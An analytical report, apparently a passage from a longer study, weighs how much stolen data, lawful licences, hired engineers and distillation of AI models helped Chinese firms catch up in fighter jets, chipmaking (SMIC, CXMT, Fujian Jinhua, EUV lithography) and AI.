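The J-20 first flew about 13 years after the F-22 and entered service about 12 years after it, so the gap barely narrowed. The FC-31 first flew 6 years after the F-35, but the J-35, its redesigned successor, entered service about 10 years after the F-35. Shenyang had built the FC-31 without a firm order from the Chinese military and then redesigned it heavily, partly for use on aircraft carriers. The gap may therefore have grown more because Shenyang lacked customers than because it struggled to absorb American technology.

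China's engines improved faster than Mauro Gilli's remarks suggested. According to the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military, the J-20 switched to the Chinese WS-10 engine at the end of 2021, more than thirty years after work on such engines began but less than three years after the interview. The more powerful WS-15 should let the J-20 cruise faster than sound without an afterburner. Observers reported a J-20 flying with two WS-15s in 2023, but China has released too little information for outsiders to judge how many squadrons have the engine or how long it lasts between overhauls.

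In December 2024, two tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying over Chengdu and Shenyang. No country had a comparable fighter in service, so Chinese designers were no longer just following a finished American aircraft, though stolen research could have contributed.

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily match America's best weapons or erode its superiority "any time soon". The first part of the prediction has held up, since China needed decades and tens of billions of dollars even with stolen data. Andrea Gilli had also said in 2019 that some countries might catch up with enough time and effort. The second part has held up less well, because China now has more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s and no longer depends on Russia for their engines. But nobody outside the two governments knows whether a J-20 is as good as an F-22, and the United States and its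 allies have several times as many F-35s as China has J-20s.

*Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) argues that measures of national power should give more weight to technologies such as artificial intelligence and 5G. The paper compares whole countries, but a country can lead in mobile networks while its jet engines are a generation behind.

### Theft, purchases and experience

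Lewis thought Russian sales and production agreements had been the most important foreign contribution to China's military production. The J-20's first engines came from these deals, as did much of Chinese industry's experience in building modern fighters. He also thought Israel had helped with avionics and aircraft design. Western aircraft companies with factories in China taught local workers to weld, machine and assemble to international standards, training that stolen files don't provide.

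Chinese spending explains much of the rest. China raised its research spending from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of national income between 1995 and 2002, while its economy was growing quickly. Lewis expected China to develop advanced manufacturing even without espionage, and he thought theft might have somewhat held back China's own innovation.

Theft most plausibly helped early in the design process, by showing which shapes and materials reduce radar reflections, which tests to plan and which mistakes to avoid. For the J-20, the thefts before 2008 matter most, but the public knows least about what was taken in them. Lewis's estimate of "years" could be right for the airframe, since the designers had little experience of stealth and Russian engines were available. The saving could also be much smaller than he thought, because nobody has published an estimate of when the J-20 would have flown without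 American data. For engines, the long delay despite samples, licences and stolen papers suggests that any saving was small compared with the decades of work that remained.

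## Chip-making secrets at SMIC, CXMT and Fujian Jinhua

Chip factories are unusually attractive targets for theft because they write down many of their production settings in a document called a process recipe. Drawings of a jet engine, by contrast, leave out the furnace settings that its maker found by trial and error. Rivals or prosecutors have linked three Chinese chipmakers to stolen recipes or designs: SMIC, which manufactures chips that other firms design, and the memory makers CXMT and Fujian Jinhua. Courts have reached different results in the three cases.

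### Why a recipe is worth stealing

A factory builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. It deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the unwanted parts and repeats the process for the next layer, with cleaning, heating and measuring in between. The recipe for a chip lists these steps in order, with the machine and conditions for each. Samsung's recipe for its 18-nanometre memory chips has roughly 600 steps, with temperatures and pressures, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

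Finding such a recipe takes years because the steps affect one another and many faults appear only in the finished chip. In an invented example, engineers are unsure about 10 of the 600 steps and have three possible settings for each, which makes 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. They can run several batches of wafers side by side, but if a batch takes two months to go through the factory, they get final results only six times a year. An engineer with the leader's recipe can start from a combination known to work.

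A factory using the copied recipe still has to achieve an acceptable yield, and if its settings are slightly wrong at every step, it will have almost nothing to sell. If each of 600 steps leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged, 55 per cent of them work at the end (0.999^600), but only 5 per cent work if each step leaves 99.5 per cent undamaged.

A stolen recipe will be slightly wrong at first, because its settings suit the machines in the original factory. Two etching machines of the same model can remove different amounts of material at the same pressure, and another supplier's machine may need quite different settings. The follower's engineers have to run wafers, measure them and correct the settings until each step gives the intended result. The intended result, such as a film's thickness, is therefore easier to transfer than the settings that produce it.

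This tuning continues after production starts, often with help from the machines' suppliers. American equipment makers kept staff in CXMT's factories until February 2025, when new US rules led them to withdraw. In *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025), TrendForce expected the withdrawal to affect CXMT's yields and its plans for new processes.

### TSMC's case against SMIC

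TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. In December 2003 it sued SMIC, a young competitor in Shanghai, for stealing its trade secrets. TSMC later filed sworn statements by former SMIC engineers, one of whom estimated that 90 per cent of SMIC's 0.18-micron process was copied from TSMC. (The number names a chip generation, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.) Others said that SMIC's staff used the code name BKM1, short for "Best Known Method 1", for TSMC.

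TSMC's complaint also included an email that Taiwanese prosecutors had seized, in which an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows, with their process targets and equipment types. The officer explained that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". Whoever wrote the list understood the tuning problem, since an engineer needs the targets and equipment types to adapt a recipe to other machines.

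The 90 per cent figure is one witness's estimate in a filing by SMIC's opponent. No court tested it, because the firms settled in January 2005, with SMIC paying $175 million, according to The Recorder's *Chip Makers Settle Trade Secrets Suit* (2005). It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If SMIC copied 450 of 500 steps, the other 50 could still have taken most of the work.

SMIC also had a lawful alternative, as it reportedly held a licence for a 0.18-micron process from Chartered Semiconductor, a Singaporean firm. TSMC bought an SMIC chip on the open market, examined it, and said that it closely resembled TSMC's chips and had little in common with Chartered's. Even if that is right, SMIC could have started from Chartered's process without the theft. The theft therefore saved only the difference between the time needed to copy TSMC's process and the time needed to get Chartered's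 working, which is probably much less than the time TSMC had spent on development.

In 2006 TSMC sued again, claiming that SMIC had broken the settlement. A California judge found a "significant probability" that SMIC was still using TSMC information in its 0.13-micron and newer processes, according to TSMC (2007), but declined to order a full injunction before trial. On 3 November 2009 a jury found that SMIC had misappropriated 61 of the 65 items TSMC listed, according to *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court* (Liu, 2009). This is the firmest finding in the dispute, but it does not establish what share of any process the 61 items made up.

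The firms settled a week later. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million in cash and accepted a judgment in TSMC's favour, according to AFP's *China's Top Chip Maker to Pay $200 Million to TSMC* (2009). TSMC had claimed more than $1 billion, and industry executives had expected an award of $1–3 billion. SMIC's 2008 revenue was about $1.4 billion on Liu's figures, so the two cash payments together came to just over a quarter of one year's sales. The payments reflect each side's fears about a trial more than the amount SMIC had saved.

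### SMIC's later generations

If copying gave SMIC a lasting advantage, it should have stayed close to TSMC in later generations. The dates of first volume production below could be wrong by about a year because firms use "production" loosely.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 micron | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years |
| 90 nanometres | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 65 nanometres | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
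| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14–16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3–4 years |

SMIC was two to three years behind in the period covered by the lawsuits, a remarkably short lag for a firm that started in 2000. The lag then grew to about four years, so SMIC lost part of its early gain but stayed ahead of where a newcomer would normally be.

The change is small, and the end of the copying is only one possible cause. TSMC was investing far more than SMIC throughout, and American and Dutch export controls affected SMIC's newest processes. SMIC had also hired engineers from TSMC, who still had their knowledge after the settlements, so we can't use the dates to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the engineers.

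### The Samsung recipe at CXMT

CXMT was set up in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. That year Samsung became the first firm to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM, after spending five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on the process. CXMT became the fourth in 2023, and South Korean prosecutors say it used Samsung's recipe.

According to the investigation, a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park copied the recipe onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016 and took them to CXMT. TechSpot reports that he wrote it out by hand because Samsung's security systems could more easily detect copied files and photographs. The recipe had about 600 steps, or about 50 to a page, which leaves enough room for each step's machine and settings but hardly any for test results or the reasons behind a choice.

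In 2022, investigators working on a separate case about stolen equipment technology found photographs of the recipe in a presentation file on a server. Park later complained that a colleague had taken pictures after he told people not to, according to Chae (채, 2026) in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, a Korean article based on reporting by the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper.

Several trials followed, and the main claims have different standing:

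| Claim | Standing by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jeon, who planned equipment purchases at CXMT, leaked and used Samsung's technology | Two courts found him guilty. He admitted it during his appeal |
| Kim, CXMT's first head of development, leaked it too | Convicted. A court gave him six years and four months after a retrial |
| Park copied the recipe by hand | Investigators' finding. Park is a fugitive and has not stood trial |
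| CXMT's chief executive demanded Samsung's recipes | Jeon's statement and testimony |
| Yang, Kim's successor, and his team leaders helped leak and use the recipe | Indictments. The trials continue |
| The leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 | Prosecutors' estimate |

The defendants are former Samsung employees, not CXMT itself. Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported Jeon's original seven-year sentence in April. The Seoul High Court cut it to five years on 22 October, partly because he had not worked on chip development himself and partly because his testimony had helped in another CXMT case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Kim was sentenced at a retrial in April, after the Supreme Court sent his case back. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed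 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that he and staff at Samsung's suppliers were accused of stealing equipment designs as well as process data.

Jeon has given the most detailed account of how the recipe helped CXMT. He testified that the firm had no research facilities when it was set up and planned from the start to use Samsung's recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. He said that in late 2016 chief executive David Wang threatened to report Korean employees to their own government if they did not bring him Samsung's recipes. Jeon also said that CXMT's own first recipe was poor. After Park joined, its engineers quickly completed all 615 steps and hardly changed their order again.

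An order in 2018 convinced Jeon that the recipe was Samsung's. CXMT bought the equipment for all its planned capacity at once, for 1.5 trillion won. A new chipmaker would normally add machines in stages, in case the process failed. Jeon said nobody would place such an order without a recipe that was certain to work.

Jeon's testimony is useful, but his job was buying machines, and he inferred the recipe's origin partly from the size of the order. A firm with patient state backers might have risked such a large order without a stolen recipe. Jeon also received a shorter sentence after he began to cooperate. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had stolen the recipe, and say that former Samsung engineers worked the process out from their own experience and memory. If they are right, CXMT still got its knowledge from Samsung, but through former employees rather than notes.

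Reports about the same wave of prosecutions also mention SK Hynix, South Korea's other large memory maker. In August 2026, a Seoul court upheld a former SK Hynix employee's sentence in a case unrelated to CXMT. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that the employee leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for jobs at Chinese firms such as Huawei's chip unit.

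### Qimonda's files and engineers

CXMT also had lawful sources. Qimonda, once Europe's leading DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2009. A Canadian patent firm's subsidiary bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 and licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019 (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

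The most useful part was a memory cell with a buried wordline, a design that puts part of each cell's switch in a trench below the surface. This saves space and reduces leakage. All three leading firms use this basic design, so finding it in a CXMT chip would not show that CXMT had copied Samsung.

Qimonda's version was for 46-nanometre chips, several generations older than 18-nanometre ones. CXMT hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could advise on which design choices to keep and how to take a cell from the laboratory into volume production. CXMT also recruited people who had worked at American firms, and reportedly dozens of Korean engineers. Prosecutors say Yang's group earned three to five times their Samsung salaries.

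Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's rise to Qimonda's technology, these recruits and money from Hefei. They mention the Korean cases only in passing. The prosecutors attribute it to Samsung's recipe and say little about Qimonda. The two explanations cover different stages. Qimonda's files could supply the cell design, while the Samsung recipe showed how to manufacture a much smaller cell.

### How much the recipe saved CXMT

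Prosecutors say the recipe let CXMT avoid much of the usual trial and error. They cite the five years and 1.6 trillion won that Samsung spent developing the process, which doesn't show how much CXMT saved. CXMT took about seven years to get from the copying in September 2016 to mass production in 2023, two more than Samsung had needed to develop the process. In that time CXMT also had to build a factory and train a workforce, while Samsung had decades of experience with both.

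The 2023 date may also overstate how long CXMT took to absorb the stolen recipe. CXMT announced its first chips in 2019, made on a 19-nanometre process, one year after the large equipment order. If that process was based on the same stolen recipe, CXMT had a sellable product about three years after the theft and spent the next four years improving it.

No one knows how long CXMT would have needed without the recipe. A firm with no laboratory might have taken longer than Samsung's five years. But the engineers CXMT hired would have remembered much of the process even if Park had written nothing down. The recipe probably still saved CXMT a few years, mainly because nothing else was blocking the programme. CXMT had the money, and foreign suppliers were still willing to sell it machines. Soviet computer factories, by contrast, could not get enough good circuits, whatever designs they had.

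The estimate of Samsung's losses is less believable. Chen and Hsiao, in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*, convert the 5 trillion won for 2024 to $3.56 billion, while Wang and colleagues put CXMT's entire revenue that year at about $3.3 billion. Samsung could have lost more than CXMT earned if the extra supply pushed prices down, but the estimate also assumes that every CXMT chip depended on the theft.

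Absorbing the technology was expensive. Hefei's state investors supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for CXMT's first phase, and after 2025, its first profitable year, the company still had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, about $5 billion. That is more than four times what Samsung spent on developing the process. Much of the loss came from spending on plant and later generations, and from selling chips in a weak market, so not all of it was the cost of absorbing the technology.

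CXMT has since become a large firm, with 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its enormous profits that year came mostly from a global shortage. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30 per cent more per bit than the leaders to make DDR5, the current standard memory for computers. They also suspect that the yield on its fourth-generation process is below the 85–90 per cent that is normal for a mature process.

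Yield is a bigger problem in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that AI processors use. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield at 35 per cent for the chips and 70 per cent for stacking them, or about 25 per cent overall. Samsung's recipe for ordinary DRAM would have helped little with stacking.

In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on a fifth-generation process and claimed it was "on par" with the most advanced in the industry, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). Wang and colleagues class the process with one that the leading firms introduced around 2021, which would put CXMT about five years behind, compared with seven for the 18-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to measure them, has not yet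 analysed the new chip. Either way, CXMT has kept improving well beyond the recipe that Park copied, and did so after the American suppliers' staff had left.

### Fujian Jinhua and Micron

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned firm that also started in 2016, paid UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop the technology Jinhua needed to enter the DRAM business. UMC had never made DRAM, so it hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory maker.

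UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft* describes what UMC admitted. Two of the recruits brought confidential Micron files. When UMC's IT department found some of them on one man's computer, his superior approved two laptops off the company network so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. One engineer used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as the minimum distance between two lines on a chip. Design rules save a newcomer a lot of testing, but each factory has to check that it can meet them.

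American prosecutors also charged Fujian Jinhua. In October 2018, before any trial, the US government barred American firms from selling it components, software or technology without a licence. Three months later, TechPowerUp relayed a Financial Times report that the firm could not get the parts and tools it needed to make DRAM. According to Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, Huawei engineers were reportedly helping to refit the factory in 2022 for a different kind of chip.

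Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024, after a non-jury trial. She found that prosecutors had not proved that the firm misappropriated Micron data that allegedly reached it through UMC, as Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported. UMC has admitted its own theft. By the time Fujian Jinhua was acquitted, the export ban had been in force for more than five years.

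When UMC pleaded guilty, a senior Justice Department official said the theft was meant to give China memory production "without spending its own time or money". Fujian Jinhua's factory complex cost about $6 billion.

### What separated the two memory makers

| | CXMT | Fujian Jinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Allegedly stolen material | Samsung's process recipe | Micron's designs, through UMC |
| Other technology | Qimonda's patents and documents | UMC's development work |
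| Experienced staff | Recruits from Samsung, Qimonda and American firms | UMC's team, led by former Micron employees |
| American equipment | Available when it built its first factory; restricted since 2022 | Cut off in October 2018 |
| Outcome | Fourth-largest DRAM maker | No known large-scale DRAM production |

CXMT placed its large equipment order in 2018, the same year Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers. The contrast fits the idea that stolen designs are of little use without the other inputs production requires. A DRAM factory depends on several specialised suppliers for machines, spare parts and visits from engineers, so losing the American suppliers can stop production even when most of the equipment is already on site.

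However, this comparison covers only two firms, and they differed in more than their access to American machines. CXMT had Qimonda's cell design, senior engineers from several competitors and a city government willing to lose money for a decade. Fujian Jinhua depended on a partner that had no experience of DRAM and soon faced criminal charges itself. Fujian Jinhua might have failed even with full access to American machines. It was also acquitted, and nobody has established how much Micron material it had. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the stolen designs would require evidence from a firm that had the tools but not the designs.

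The United States put YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, on the same export blacklist in December 2022. YMTC still went ahead with a third factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third chipmaking fab in Wuhan despite U.S. sanctions*. In the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third in the world by flash shipments. By 2022 YMTC already had running factories, its own chip design and more Chinese equipment to choose from. Losing foreign tools seems to do the most damage before a firm has its first production line working.

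### A Chinese lithography prototype

The hardest machine to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest patterns. Its light has a much shorter wavelength than the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light in older machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, which sell for about $250 million each, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. The most advanced AI chips depend on these machines, so access to them also affects how much computing power a country has for running AI models.

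Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype in early 2025. Two people familiar with the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the firms and institutes involved. Chinese authorities did not comment, and the account rests mainly on anonymous sources.

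The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's machines, which are the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Such machines produce the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with mirrors. The mirrors were the main obstacle, because the team could not obtain optical systems like those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

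The laboratory combines several methods that Soviet programmes used. It salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries and reportedly uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus when they succeed.

Reuters' sources thought the reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which fits what Collins found among laser builders. Their involvement also makes the legal position less clear than in the Samsung cases, because hiring a retired engineer is not in itself theft. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against former employees in the programme. In 2019 a court awarded ASML $845 million against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he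 filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and says commercial chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. Getting from prototype to chips in three to five years would be far quicker, but making a working chip on a test machine is much easier than commercial production, where the machine has to run reliably for months at a good yield. The Chinese team also has the advantage of knowing that the method works, which it learned from ASML's success rather than from anything stolen.

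Since then, China has made clearer progress with the older technology. A state-owned firm in Shanghai has started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The firm planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are still far behind ASML's equivalents.

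The newest public result in EUV is a 15-watt light source that the start-up Langdao Silex presented in October 2026. The company claimed that 90 per cent of it was made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production, with power and stability the main problems. ASML's production machines have used sources of about 250 watts or more, so at 15 watts each exposure would take roughly sixteen times as long.

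Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Neither was speaking from inside knowledge of the Shenzhen prototype, and a start-up's light source is weak evidence of what a secret government laboratory can do. No one has reported since December 2025 that the Shenzhen machine has produced a chip.

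## Copying in AI so far: distillation and stolen company files

Chinese AI companies have much less computing power than the American leaders, partly because export controls keep the best chips from them. American companies and government agencies accuse several of them of making up some of the difference through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Distillation does not require stealing the stronger model's weights. In a separate case, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing files about the computing systems Google uses to train its models.

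### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other model the student. A follower that wants to distil a rival's model goes through four steps:

1. It writes many thousands of tasks of the kind it wants the student to do well, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
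4. It trains the student on the rest. Each training step changes the student's weights slightly, so that the teacher's answer becomes a more likely output.

The student has usually already completed the first and longest stage of its training, on large amounts of ordinary text. Distillation then replaces part of the later training.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. It meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible output, as well as on the finished text. If the teacher gives one word a 60 per cent chance, a second 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent, a student with the full list learns that the second word was also a reasonable choice. An outside customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, and so learns less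 from each answer.

Distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour on the tasks in the training set and on similar ones. A student trained on programming answers will probably not pick up the teacher's knowledge of medicine. The follower does not get the teacher's weights or its training secrets, meaning the unpublished methods, data and code used to build it. The follower also still needs computing power to train the student and run it for users.

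But distillation has one advantage over stolen blueprints, because the follower can ask the teacher model for more examples wherever the student model is weak. A thief with Concorde drawings could not ask the designers for more information. The teacher can also generate practice tasks and grade the student's attempts, which helps with reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from the scores it receives.

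### The allegations

According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese firm DeepSeek had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

The most detailed allegation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in breach of its terms of service.

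In a memo on 23 April, the White House also accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six firms in a joint advisory, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

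| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies allege, according to Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used American outputs to help train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Has improved its Kimi models in software engineering and mathematics since at least mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Among four firms that copied abilities ranging from coding and customer service to reasoning |
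| Z.AI | Not named | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, to develop reasoning |
| Alibaba, StepFun | Not named | Among the same four firms as MiniMax |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of Anthropic's total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent. DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so copying that began only in late 2024 would have had little time to influence either. But the agencies wrote "at least", so the copying may have begun earlier, and it could also have helped the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released later.

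Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It also competes with these firms and supports export controls. It argues that the firms' rapid progress is not evidence that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models. Anthropic therefore has a reason to rate distillation's contribution highly.

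Performance alone is weak evidence of copying. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it matched leading Western models, critics immediately accused it of distillation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. But separate teams can reach similar results, as the designers of Concorde and the Tu-144 did. Researchers have also looked for copying by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. This comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

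### The replies

China's foreign ministry called the White House memo's charge "slander", according to a press report relayed in 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft. China says it's slander*.

American firms object to distillation without permission, not to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The NSA also considers it a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the firms it accuses are competitors. A company that breaks a service's terms to distil a model has not taken a secret file, so distillation is closer to the lawful imitation that Mansfield measured than to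 Su Bin's theft of aircraft data.

### What distillation saves

Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. According to the NSA's announcement, distillation spares Chinese firms high spending on research, computing power and electricity. Neither says how much any named firm saved. The agencies behind the announcement dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

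Better evidence comes from companies that distilled models openly. DeepSeek used its own R1 to train several smaller models, including four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table counts the parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) that each model uses per token.

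| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of the teacher's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less computing power in their initial training to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. It finds such a large difference suspicious and warns against relying on single tests, since developers can tune a distilled model to a few benchmarks while it remains weak elsewhere.

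DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to train the Qwen models. If an exchange with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times the Qwen training set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion, less than half of that set. Lambert thought an amount like MiniMax's could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

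Two other comparisons cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

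Epoch AI tentatively concludes from these cases that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. Some cases measure a reduction in training tokens, which saves computing power only during training, while others measure a reduction in parameters, which also saves it when the model runs. The figures come from companies with full access to the teacher model or to carefully prepared data, so an outsider might save less.

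None of this evidence shows how much time distillation saves. A follower cannot start distilling a model until it has access to it, and then has to collect the answers, train the student model and test it. Collection can start very soon after a release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the follower has to repeat this for each new model, as Soviet computer designers had to with IBM's machines, and the leader can keep its best models private or sell them only to selected customers.

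### Whether copying favours firms with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI asks whether firms like these two can make up for this by using their computing power more efficiently. A new method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times as much computing power as the follower. A technique that doubles what both firms can do with their computing power leaves the ratio at 10 to 1. If distillation quadruples what the follower can do and does nothing for the leader, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1.

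Inventing better methods probably favours the leaders, according to Epoch AI, because they can afford more experiments and pay researchers more. Imitating published or rumoured methods is quick but helps leaders as well as followers. A small academic team knew only the outlines of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came close to matching it within seven months, scoring 80 per cent on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90 per cent. Several laboratories also built reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. As with the TEA laser, it was valuable just to know that the approach worked, so some of the Chinese firms' speed can be explained without distillation.

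Distillation is the method most likely to favour the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. It also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning, and practice environments for it, before their models can reason well across many kinds of task.

The agencies make a stronger claim in their advisory, which CyberScoop quotes as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy. This is hard to reconcile with the spending of at least two of the six firms. Epoch AI shows that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Copying has therefore not spared them most of that research. Some of the experiments may have been attempts to make distillation work better, but those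 would also be part of the absorption cost.

### The files Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on connecting AI chips into clusters. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide its training among thousands of chips, and the software that coordinates them largely determines how long training takes.

From May 2022 to the spring of 2023, Ding copied internal documents into his notes and uploaded them to a personal account. The Wire China, which followed his trial, reports that there were more than 1,200 documents, with over 14,000 pages in total. The government alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained a total of 105 trade secrets.

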